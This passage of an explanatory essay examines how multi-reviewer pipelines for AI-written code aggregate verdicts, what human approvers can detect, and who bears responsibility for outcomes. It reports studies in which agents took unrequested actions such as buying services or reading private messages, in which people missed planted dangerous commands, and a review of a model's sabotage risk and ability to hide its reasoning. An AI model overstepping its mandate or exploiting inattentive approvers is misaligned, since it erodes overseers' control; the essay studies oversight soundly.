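A larger panel can also accept every premise without reaching a verdict. Suppose a finding needs four votes out of five. Two reviewers accept every premise, and the other three each reject a different one. Every premise passes 4–1, but the 3–2 vote against deployment is too narrow to settle the verdict. The company could add whatever follows from the accepted findings, which would mean deploying the change despite the 3–2 vote. This keeps the output consistent but gives up independence, because the votes on the premises determine the verdict. At least one reviewer will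 always support a deployment reached this way, because fewer than a quarter of reviewers can reject any one of the three premises.

List says that supermajority rules may suit groups with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, but that these rules risk stalemate because a small minority can keep any question open. In a pipeline, the result of a stalemate depends on what the software does when there is no verdict. A change waiting for approval stays off the servers, but an agent under observation may keep working unless the software pauses it while the question is open.

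### Settling the questions in order

Sequential priority, in which earlier answers bind later ones, gives up independence. In the case with three objections, it approves the change if deployment is decided last. In every other order, it refuses the change and records the last premise decided as failed. If that premise is scope, the final record lists the change as correct and secure but out of scope, which matches H's answers. The record matches B's answers if the last premise is security, and A's if it is correctness.

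The company therefore always gets a full set of reasons, but the order of the questions determines which reviewer's reasons they are. The script also has to check that each new answer is consistent with the earlier ones. This is easy for a short checklist but can take a lot of computation for complicated policies. Nagai and Ono identify this check as the bottleneck in a related procedure and find a quick way to do it for the statements they study.

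### The nearest consistent answers

A distance-based rule finds a compromise by comparing every consistent set of answers the group could give with each reviewer's answers and selecting the set with the fewest total disagreements. The case with three objections has eight consistent sets.

| The group's answers | Disagreements with A, B and H in total |
|---|---|
| No faults, deploy | 6 |
| One fault, refuse (three versions) | 4 |
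| Two faults, refuse (three versions) | 5 |
| Three faults, refuse | 6 |

Deploying the change scores 6 because each of the three reviewers rejects one premise and deployment. The reviewers' own sets of answers tie for the best score, 4. A's answers, for example, differ from B's on correctness and security, and from H's on correctness and scope. The rule therefore rejects the change but doesn't determine which of the three possible faults it has.

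Ties like this are common enough that *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* defines the distance-based rule as returning a set of winners, to which a user can add a tie-breaker. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (2015) defines rules in general this way. Here every winning set of answers includes "refuse", so the company can act on the verdict and leave the fault undecided. In the first table, the answers of A, B and H again tie at 4, but A's verdict is "deploy" and the other two verdicts are "refuse". The distance-based rule therefore can't settle the original doctrinal paradox with three reviewers unless the company adds a tie-breaker.

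For a checklist, there is a much quicker way to find the result. Let n be the number of reviewers, v the number who accept every premise, and x the number who reject some particular premise. Suppose we start with "no faults, deploy" and change it to "this premise fails, refuse". Disagreements about the premise go from x to n − x, and disagreements about deployment go from n − v to v. The total changes by

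(n − 2x) + (2v − n) = 2(v − x).

Deployment therefore wins if and only if, for each premise, the reviewers who accept every premise outnumber those who reject that one. Each premise then also has a majority, so adding further faults only increases disagreement. With two premises, this rule is the compromise from the discussion of accuracy. It can approve a change that most reviewers would refuse, but not one that all of them would refuse, because v would then be zero.

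That guarantee depends on how the company records its questions. Suppose the log has four equivalent entries for each premise, so a reviewer who thinks the change is insecure must record that judgment four times. Each reviewer now disagrees with "no faults, deploy" on four entries and on deployment, which makes 15 disagreements in total. A's answers differ from B's on eight entries and from H's on eight, which makes 16. Under the distance-based rule, the company would therefore deploy the change even though every reviewer voted against it. A company that uses this rule should remove duplicate questions or give deployment more weight.

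Computation can also be a problem for complicated policies. Thirty independent yes-or-no premises allow more than a billion consistent sets of answers. Endriss and colleagues prove that finding the best set is, in general, at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. They also show how to write the search as linear constraints on whole numbers, which standard software can often solve for problems of moderate size.

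The distance-based rule gives up independence, so reviewers can sometimes manipulate the result. In the earlier example of five reviewers, two accept everything and three each reject a different premise. The rule deploys the change because two reviewers accept deployment and only one rejects any given premise. If one of the three objectors falsely rejects a second premise, two reviewers now reject that premise, which produces a tie. If ties count as refusals, the objector has blocked the change.

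### Adopting one reviewer's answers

Since the reviewers' own answers did best in that case, the company could consider only those. Endriss and Grandi, in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter*, study rules that choose one participant and adopt that participant's answers to every question. Unlike a dictator, the chosen participant can change from case to case. If all the participants are consistent, the output is consistent too, under any policy. Only rules of this kind guarantee this.

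Their "average-voter rule" chooses the participant whose answers have the fewest total disagreements with everyone else's. In one of their examples, 41 people vote on three proposals:

| Voters | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | no | yes |
| 11 | yes | yes | no |

All three proposals have majorities, and accepting all of them would produce only 41 disagreements, one per voter. If the budget covers only two, the average-voter rule adopts the answers of the largest group, which produce 42 disagreements, the fewest possible within that budget.

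The "majority-voter rule" instead chooses the participant whose answers are closest to the majority answers. It needs slightly less computation but can pick someone unusual. In another example, 23 people answer five questions, and the majority answer to each is no. Ten people say yes only to the second and third questions, ten only to the fourth and fifth, two only to the first, and one to all but the first. The majority-voter rule adopts the answers of the group of two, which differ from the majority answers on only one question. Those answers differ from the other participants' answers 65 times in total, compared with 48 for the answers of either group of ten. The average-voter rule seems the better choice for a pipeline, since the extra computation is trivial.

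Both rules are fast even for large panels, and Endriss and Grandi prove that the rules' answers always produce less than twice the disagreement of the best consistent set, unless that set produces none. Both rules give up independence and can end in ties. A, B and H are equally representative in the case with three objections, so the company refuses the change but needs a tie-breaker to choose a reason. In the first table, the verdict is tied too.

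The advantage of this rule is that at least one reviewer endorses the whole result, including the reasons. This depends on reviewers answering honestly, since the rule can also adopt a false report. At least one reviewer must also have answered every question, so the rule can't be used in a pipeline of specialists who each check one premise. If the reviewers are models, the script should first exclude any model whose own answers contradict one another.

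Adopting one reviewer's answers means adopting all of that reviewer's mistakes. Suppose three independent reviewers each have a 90% chance of judging each of twenty premises correctly. Majority votes get all twenty right about 57% of the time. The chance that at least one reviewer gets all twenty right is about 32%, so no method of choosing one reviewer's answers can produce a fully correct set more often than that. On a long checklist, a combination of answers that nobody submitted may be more accurate than any reviewer's own.

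### Sending the conflict to a person

A script can also calculate both the premise-based and conclusion-based verdicts, act when they agree, and send the case to a person when they don't. In the case with three objections, the change waits while the person looks at the date handling, the input field and the logging module. This rule gives up completeness until the person decides, and anonymity once they do.

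List and Pettit describe a similar arrangement, in which one person has the authority to decide only when the group's judgments conflict. They add that this authority can be provisional, with a right of appeal if enough members think the person has used it badly. If H takes this role in the software company, H's vote settles every conflict, including those caused by H's mistakes. An engineer who wasn't on the panel would be a better choice.

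The number of cases a person reviews depends on what counts as a conflict. In the earlier model with three premises and an 80% acceptance rate, a person would review about 200 of every thousand changes if every disagreement between the rules counted, but about 13 if only unendorsed approvals did. If wrong approvals are much more harmful than wrong refusals, a company with little staff time could send just those 13 to a person and use the conclusion-based rule for the rest.

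Reviewers can manipulate this arrangement too. In the first table, the rules disagree, so a person would see the case. If B falsely adds an objection to correctness, that premise fails 2–1 and both rules refuse the change. B gets the refusal without anyone checking whether the input field is unsafe. The company can discourage this by also sending the same person a random sample of cases where the rules agree, to test the objections in them.

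### The rules compared

The table compares the rules on a plain checklist whose premises must all hold, assuming that reviewers answer every question consistently and honestly.

| Rule | Condition given up | Can it approve what every reviewer rejects? | Does the group get reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based, simple majorities | Independence | Yes, with three or more premises | Yes |
| Conclusion-based | Completeness | No | No, only individual objections |
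| Veto on every premise | Pairwise neutrality | No | Yes, though perhaps a combination that no reviewer accepts |
| Supermajority above (s − 1)/s | Completeness | No | Only where enough reviewers agree |
| Sequential priority | Independence | Yes, if deployment comes last | Yes, but they can depend on the order |
| Distance-based | Independence | No, unless the log repeats questions | Yes, unless there is a tie |
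| Most representative reviewer | Independence | No | Yes, those of one reviewer, unless there is a tie |
| Person decides conflicts | Completeness, then anonymity | Yes, if the person overrules everyone | Yes, if the person must give them |

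## What a human approver can and cannot catch

A person can settle a conflict between reviewers only if she knows it exists. Suppose the company keeps the premise-based rule but deploys nothing until an engineer from outside the panel approves it. She receives the case with three objections, where every premise passes 2–1 and the script recommends deployment. How likely she is to notice that all three reviewers would refuse depends on what the company shows her.

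### Four versions of the approval screen

| What the approver sees | What she can detect | What she can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict, "deploy" | Nothing about the votes | Any disagreement |
| The tallies, 2–1 on each premise | Someone doubts each premise, and possibly nobody wants to deploy | Who raised which doubt |
| The whole profile | All three reviewers would refuse | Whether any objection is right |
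| The raw case (the code, its tests and the task) | Faults in the change, including any that the whole panel missed | The reviewers' refusals |

Many companies would add a short summary to the verdict, such as "all three checks passed". This is true, because a check passes when a majority accepts it, but it leaves out the three refusals. The approver also learns nothing new from it, since the script recommends deployment only when all three checks pass. Three consistent reviewers can judge the three checks in 512 ways, and 64 of these lead to the same summary. In one of the 64, every reviewer accepts every check, and in six, every reviewer would refuse deployment. If the reviewers are independent and accept each check 80% of the time, about one such summary in 57 leaves out three refusals, and 28% leave out at least two.

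The tallies are more useful. Each of the three premises has one vote against it, which any of the three reviewers could have cast, so 27 profiles are possible. In three of them, one reviewer cast all the noes and the other two would deploy. In 18, two reviewers split the noes and only the third would deploy. In the other six, each reviewer cast one no and nobody would deploy. If all 27 are equally likely, there is a 22% chance that nobody wants to deploy and an 89% chance that most reviewers don't want to. If there are fewer noes than reviewers, the approver can also be sure that at least one reviewer would deploy.

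An approver who sees the whole profile can read across each row and see that it implies a refusal. She could still miss this, because six of the nine answers on the premises are yes. The script can help by printing "0 of 3 reviewers would deploy" above the table. She can then check the dates, the input field and the logging module.

More detail doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they had a full record of the agent's steps. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly changed their final accuracy.

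An approver who sees only the raw case in effect becomes a fourth reviewer. She may find a fault that A, B and H all missed, perhaps because they trusted the same misleading comment. But she doesn't know about B's objection, so she has to search the whole change and may overlook the input field. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a similar approach in workshops where participants had to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Most of them set out to grade every test themselves and compare the marks, but after thinking it over, they found it more realistic to check only some.

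The company can combine the last two designs by giving the approver the raw case, recording her answers and only then showing her the profile. Her first answers don't depend on the panel's, and she still learns about the three objections. The combined design takes the most time, so the company may want to save it for cases where the premise-based and conclusion-based rules disagree.

### Vetoes, full power and earlier votes

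An approver with only a veto can block a deployment that the script recommends, which is enough in the case with three objections. But they can't deploy a change that the script rejects, even if the change is sound. An approver with full power can decide either way.

Neither power helps if the case never reaches the approver. In the alarm example, no fault had the required two reports, so the script had nothing to send for approval. The approver could have helped only if she had seen single reports and been able to stop the agent without waiting for a request.

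Her decision can also bring back the contradiction that the premise-based rule removed. If she vetoes the change and the script leaves the other entries alone, the company will have recorded that the change is correct, secure and in scope but should not be deployed. The company can prevent this by asking her which premise she thinks fails and correcting that entry. If she can't name one, the checklist may lack a requirement, such as that the change be easy to undo.

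Suppose H is the approver as well as a reviewer, and vetoes every change that H voted against. The pipeline can then never deploy a change that every reviewer rejected, because H must have voted for any change that is deployed. But if H overlooked a fault as a reviewer, H will probably overlook it again as the approver.

Suppose there are three premises and everyone is right about each one 80% of the time. H repeats the earlier answers, while a new approver studies the raw case and makes independent mistakes.

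| Who has the veto | Sound changes deployed | Changes with one fault deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72% | 8.3% |
| H, who has already voted | 45% | 4.2% |
| A new approver | 37% | 1.1% |

The new approver stops most of the faulty changes that get past the panel, but also blocks about half of the sound ones. Both effects depend on her studying the change. If she signs everything, the results are the same as with no veto.

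### How often approvers say no

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes.

A careful approver would accept nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Yet Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it refused 90% of the actions in which an agent had gone too far in a separate test with artificial cases. They also note that human users approve some commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they are tired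 or lack the expertise.

Testing whether approvers are paying attention requires planting a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Letting either the tester or the automated check veto each command would have stopped 89.6%, so the human veto would have added very little.

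Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with nothing of their own at risk. An engineer protecting her own company's servers may read permission requests more carefully.

People did better in a simpler setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in a session that lasted about 11 minutes on average. The assistant tried to take 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the seven others, so they were not approving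 everything by reflex. The 40% falls to 32% without a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of them allowed. Yan counted any unrequested action as overreach, even one the user might welcome, so some participants may have allowed the call because they liked the idea.

Sending people fewer but more suspicious requests didn't appear to make them stricter. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled eight routine actions itself and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. So a company that sends its approver only the cases where the two rules disagree can't assume she will be suspicious of them, and it should tell her why each case reached her.

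The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users of Claude Code let it work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt their agents more often. They may be watching for signs of trouble instead of routinely approving actions, which works only when the trouble is visible.

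### When all the checks pass

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the case of the summary "all three checks passed". The researchers gave 36 programmers short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed all the automatic checks provided. The programmers knew these checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code and run their own tests.

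Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Python beginners fixed 17% of these defects, while advanced Python programmers fixed 57%.

In 65 of the 71 failures, the programmers did some checking beyond what the task required, but it was often the wrong kind. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, the programmers produced evidence that could expose the defect. They misread it in five of these, and in four others they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

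This suggests a practical reason to show the approver the whole profile. From B's objection, she can tell that she should try running a command through the input field, which she couldn't learn from "all three checks passed." Dissanayake and colleagues didn't study whether seeing other reviewers' objections helps approvers, so that would need its own experiment.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. The programmers fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

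Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, can also depend on how much effort it takes to object. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions that carried an AI label. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. The earlier proposal that an approver must name the failed premise could therefore discourage vetoes, because it makes a veto more work than a signature. The company could even this out by also requiring a short reason for each approval.

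Approvers have a difficult job even if they are willing to object. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that approvers must assess each decision as an expert would, anticipate side effects and keep track of what the agent has already done, and that current interfaces don't support this. There is little evidence from ordinary work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or is mainly conceptual.

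### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Doubts about human oversight predate AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look more legitimate than they are. He wanted agencies to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

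The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The company's code review is probably not in this category, but a pipeline that used the same kind of checklist to assess job applicants could be.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and stop the system safely.

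A person who can reverse a pipeline's outputs can correct wrong rejections, which a veto over approvals does not allow. In hiring, the most harmful mistake may be rejecting a good applicant, and a person who only signs off on job offers would never see that mistake.

Article 14 doesn't prescribe any of the four screens, but showing the whole profile of votes seems to fit its purpose better than showing only "all three checks passed". A company could argue that a person who sees only that verdict can still override it, but she would find it hard to detect an anomaly in the votes or interpret the verdict correctly.

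Compliance may be hard to judge. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button, but needs something like Anthropic's test with planted commands to learn whether people would press it in time. Such experiments would also provide the kind of evidence Green asked for.

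The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

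A single approver won't be enough for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

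A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Like H, that person may already have formed an opinion before being asked to verify it.

### Do two confirmations test the premises?

If two people with consistent judgments both confirm that the company should deploy a change, they are committed to every premise on the checklist, but they may never have considered each premise separately. Similarly, someone can confirm a face match because the two pictures look alike, without asking whether the camera image is sharp enough to compare.

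If any one of several reasons is enough for a verdict, careful people can confirm it without sharing a reason. Suppose the company allows a risky change if tests have shown it to be harmless or if an engineer can undo it within a minute. One verifier trusts the tests but doubts anyone could undo the change that quickly. The other thinks an engineer could undo it in time but doubts the tests. Both confirm the change, although each rejects the other's only reason. If both doubts are right, the change meets neither condition, even though both verifiers confirmed it.

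A second person also helps least where mistakes are hardest to see. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed between 8% and 75% of the hidden defects, depending on the task. Two people working independently at those rates would catch about 15% of the harder defects and 94% of the easier ones. If both people tend to make the same mistake, the second adds even less.

Talking to each other might help the verifiers. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 46 students logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right on 13 of 19. Groups of four relied on the advice less than individuals did, though there were only six groups. The requirement to verify "separately" presumably means that each person must reach an answer alone, but two verifiers could do that first and then compare their reasons. Comparing reasons would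 reveal a disagreement like the one about the tests.

Outside reviews of AI companies' own risk assessments show the same kind of agreement. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it disputed a supporting claim about whether one of the models could hide its reasoning, and relied partly on experience with earlier models instead. Anthropic replied that the report's team largely agreed with its reviewers but didn't endorse every concern.

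The disagreement about reasons was sharper the following year. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had only that evidence. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

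If an approver's screen showed only that Anthropic and METR both considered the risk very low, she might assume that METR had found Anthropic's argument sound. She also could not tell that METR's agreement depended on evidence about that particular model, which someone would have to gather again for a more capable one.

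## Who could have prevented the outcome

If an approved change turns out to be harmful, the company will want to know who could have stopped it. Anyone who knows the rule and the recorded answers can work out which participants could have changed the result, without knowing what they were thinking. An outcome is a responsibility gap, or responsibility void, if no single participant is responsible for it under a stated definition of responsibility. The same outcome can be a gap under one definition but not another.

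### Changing the outcome and guaranteeing it

In the case with three objections, A rejected only correctness, B only security and H only scope, and the pipeline deployed the change under the premise-based rule. Suppose B was right and attackers later ran commands through the input field.

A participant was pivotal if changing only that participant's answer would have changed the outcome. All three reviewers were pivotal. Each premise passed 2–1, so any reviewer could have blocked the change by rejecting one more premise. Reviewer A, for instance, called the change incorrect and could have blocked it by also calling it insecure.

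*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which a participant is responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. If the reviewers answer at the same time, none of them has such a strategy. For example, if B and H had accepted all three premises, the change would have passed even if A had rejected them all. Under this test, the deployment is a responsibility gap because no reviewer is responsible for it, although every reviewer was pivotal.

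The pivotal test produces gaps in other cases. If all three reviewers accept every premise, each premise passes 3–0. No reviewer is then pivotal, because none could have changed the result alone, even though all three approved the change.

Answering in turn can give reviewers a guaranteed way to prevent an outcome that they would otherwise lack. Suppose A answers first, then B, then H, and each sees the earlier answers. Once A has rejected correctness, B can make that premise fail by rejecting it too, and so can H if B doesn't. B and H are then both responsible for the deployment, while A is not, although all three raised one objection each. Naumov and Tao call it diffusion of responsibility when more than one participant is responsible for the same outcome.

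Who could have prevented a harm also depends on how broadly we describe it. In an example from *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), three factories each choose a lake to dump a pollutant in. One factory could have saved the fish in Lake B by choosing Lake A. But if the factories choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that the fish in all three lakes survive.

### Did each reviewer do enough?

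*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) discusses the same pattern of votes in a committee that must decide whether to interview a job candidate. In the paper's definition, members are responsible for a decision if they could have cast a better vote for avoiding it, even if that vote would not have guaranteed avoiding it. One vote is better than another if it avoids the decision in every case where the other would, and in at least one more.

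With a checklist, the best way to avoid deployment is to reject every premise. A, B and H each accepted two premises, so all three are responsible. They would also all be responsible if they had accepted all the premises.

B is therefore responsible for the attack despite having warned about the input field. To escape responsibility, B would have had to call the change incorrect and out of scope, which B didn't believe. Duijf and Van De Putte acknowledge that, under their definition, people may need to vote untruthfully to avoid responsibility.

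Pettit, by contrast, thinks nobody is responsible in such cases. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, reply that his conclusion holds only if strategic voting is not a reasonable option, and they think it is reasonable for committee members. Their reply is less convincing for a pipeline. The company wants the reviewers' answers as evidence and may have told its models to report exactly what they find, so it can hardly blame B for doing that.

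| Definition of responsibility | Responsible after three separate objections | Responsible after everyone accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | A, B and H | Nobody |
| Had a guarantee, all answering at once | Nobody | Nobody |
| Had a guarantee, answering in the order A, B, H | B and H | Nobody |
| Could have cast a better vote, any answer allowed | A, B and H | A, B and H |
| Could have cast a better vote, only honest answers allowed | Nobody | Nobody |

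Duijf and Van De Putte prove that if any answer is allowed, there are no gaps when each premise always pushes the verdict in the same direction. A checklist meets this condition because accepting a premise can only help a change pass. More generally, a decision can be a gap exactly when some vote would produce it if everyone cast that vote, even though no other vote is better at avoiding it.

One example is a committee of three experts judging a farm policy. The government should adopt the policy if it creates no inequality between farmers and produces a food surplus exactly when society needs one. All three experts report that the policy creates no inequality but produces an unneeded surplus, so the government rejects it. No expert could have cast a better vote for avoiding the rejection, because denying the surplus would have helped if the others saw no need for one but hurt if they did.

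The software company has the same problem if, as in the earlier example, it sends partly sound changes back for repair and discards those that meet no requirement. Accepting a premise can move a change from repair to deployment, or from the discard pile to repair. No vote is therefore better than any other at avoiding repair, so nobody is responsible for sending a change back. If the change was an urgent security fix, no reviewer is responsible for the harm that the delay causes.

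These results assume that a lone dissenter can never decide a premise, so they don't cover a checklist on which every reviewer has a veto.

### Gaps, fragments and dictators

Braham and van Hees set three conditions for responsibility. The person must be able to plan and to tell right from wrong, must have contributed causally to the outcome, and must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. Because of the third condition, their account depends on what the person thought others would probably do, whereas Duijf and Van De Putte consider every possible combination of votes without assigning probabilities.

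Braham and van Hees also study fragmentation, in which people are responsible for different features of one outcome. In their example, an economics department must hire Ben, Alice or Charlie. Ben and Alice are voting theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a voting theorist, but not for it hiring a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

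They prove that a procedure with neither gaps nor fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one participant can force any outcome. The proof assumes at least three outcomes, so it applies to a choice between deploying, repairing and discarding but not to a yes-or-no choice. The proof also shows only that some combination of actions leads to a gap or fragmentation, and other combinations may lead to neither.

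Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than gaps, because people who know they will be responsible for a harm have a reason to prevent it. Fragmentation makes it harder to compare how much blame two people deserve, but it often just reflects their different roles, as when a security specialist is responsible for a missed attack and someone else for a missed deadline.

### One person who can decide either way

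A plain yes-or-no procedure can avoid gaps without having a permanent dictator. Naumov and Tao (2025) studied procedures that run in several steps, with participants acting at the same time within each step. According to *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), Naumov and Tao proved that if everyone can see what has happened so far, such a procedure has no gaps if and only if every path through it contains a point at which one participant can secure either outcome. They call this an "elected dictatorship" because that participant can differ from path to path.

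One half of the theorem is easy to prove. A participant who could have secured either outcome could have prevented the one that occurred, and so is responsible for it.

For the other half, suppose a procedure has no gaps, and consider the first point on any path at which someone can guarantee an outcome. Say H can guarantee a refusal there. If H uses that power, the company refuses the change whatever the others do. Since there are no gaps, someone must be responsible for this refusal, so someone must have been able to guarantee deployment. That can't have happened earlier, because nobody could guarantee anything before this point. The person must be H, because nobody else can guarantee deployment while H can still guarantee a refusal. So whatever the others do, H reaches a point where H could switch to guaranteeing deployment. H could therefore have guaranteed either outcome from the first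 point, by planning to make that switch.

Suppose the approver sees only the changes that the script recommends. She can deploy or refuse a change that the panel passes, so she is responsible for either result, but she can do nothing about a change that the panel rejects. The reviewers couldn't have guaranteed deployment either, since she might have refused the change even if they had passed it. A wrongful rejection by the panel is therefore always a responsibility gap.

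Jiang and Naumov describe the same structure in clemency decisions for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a prisoner receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. The board decides first, and if it turns down an innocent prisoner, the governor can't prevent the execution. The board couldn't have prevented it either, because the governor could have refused clemency even with the board's support.

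The company can close its gap by sending every case to the approver and giving her full power to decide it, or by letting her reopen any refusal. The reviewers then become her advisers. This puts one identifiable person in charge of every outcome, but it doesn't give her the time or information to decide well.

Missing information also complicates the theorem. Suppose the harm is a wrong verdict of either kind, and the approver's screen shows only that all checks passed. One of her two buttons would avoid the harm, but she doesn't know which. If a strategy counts only when the participant knows it would work, she is not responsible for the wrong verdict, even though she had the final say. According to Jiang and Naumov, Naumov and Tao found no exact match between gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships in this setting. The gap-free procedures lie strictly between a narrower and a broader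 version of elected dictatorship, which they call "epistemic" and "semi-epistemic."

### Responsible for the gap

Changing the order in which people act can sometimes remove a gap. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team must send a woman and a man in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes separately, and none of the colours match. None of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses last and can see what the two men are wearing, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. If she chooses first, either man can match her, so they share the responsibility. But the clemency case has a gap whether the board or the governor goes first.

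For a panel of three reviewers and three premises, a script can find every gap by trying all 512 combinations of answers. Large procedures are much harder to check. Ruling out gaps requires showing that, for every harmful combination of actions, some participant could have taken an action that would have prevented the harm no matter how others responded later. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems.

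Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, consider who is responsible for a gap, where nobody is responsible for an outcome. If a conference assigns a paper to a reviewer who never reads it, that reviewer is responsible for the missing review. If nobody assigned the paper, no reviewer is responsible, but the conference chair has second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that no reviewer is responsible.

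Suppose A, B and H answer in turn, and the approver sees only the changes that pass. The panel rejects a sound change because A and H wrongly call it insecure. Nobody is responsible for the refusal in the ordinary sense. But H, who answered last, could have accepted every premise, which would have sent the change to the approver and made her responsible for what happened next. H is therefore second-order responsible. If A and B had both called the change insecure, H couldn't have passed it. But either A or B could have ensured that H was able to pass it by accepting every premise, so they are third-order responsible.

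Jiang and Naumov prove that when n participants each act once in turn, someone is always responsible at some order up to n. The participants can include the pipeline's designer. If an engineer acts first by deciding which cases the approver will see, that engineer is second-order responsible for every wrongful refusal by the panel, because sending all cases to the approver would have left no responsibility gap.

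That conclusion seems fair to the engineer, who could foresee the problem, but less fair to B. B's only fault was an honest but mistaken opinion about security, and hiding that opinion was the only way B could have protected the approver's power to decide.

### Is the power to prevent enough for blame?

Jiang and Naumov's first example shows how far the guarantee test can depart from ordinary blame. The uncle of one of them braked when a traffic light turned yellow, and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so only the uncle could have prevented the crash, by driving on. Under the test, the uncle is responsible and the lorry driver is not, even though the uncle was trying to obey the law.

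Part of the problem is that the example starts too late. The lorry driver could have kept a greater distance a minute earlier, and a model that included that choice might give a different answer. Similarly, a model of the pipeline that starts with the reviewers' votes leaves out the earlier choice to hire a careless reviewer or skip a test.

The test can also excuse people who seem blameworthy. If all three reviewers carelessly accept every premise, none of them could have guaranteed a refusal, so none is responsible under the test. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised a similar objection in 1969 to the principle behind the test, which is that people are responsible for what they did "only if" they could have done otherwise. In his example, a person freely chooses an act that a hidden onlooker would otherwise have forced them to perform. The person could not have avoided the act but still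 seems responsible.

Some researchers instead hold people responsible for actions that made the outcome certain. On this view, the clemency board and the governor are both responsible if both refuse, since either refusal alone is enough. But this view doesn't settle who was responsible in the case of the careless reviewers. A premise needs two votes to pass, so no single reviewer made deployment certain.

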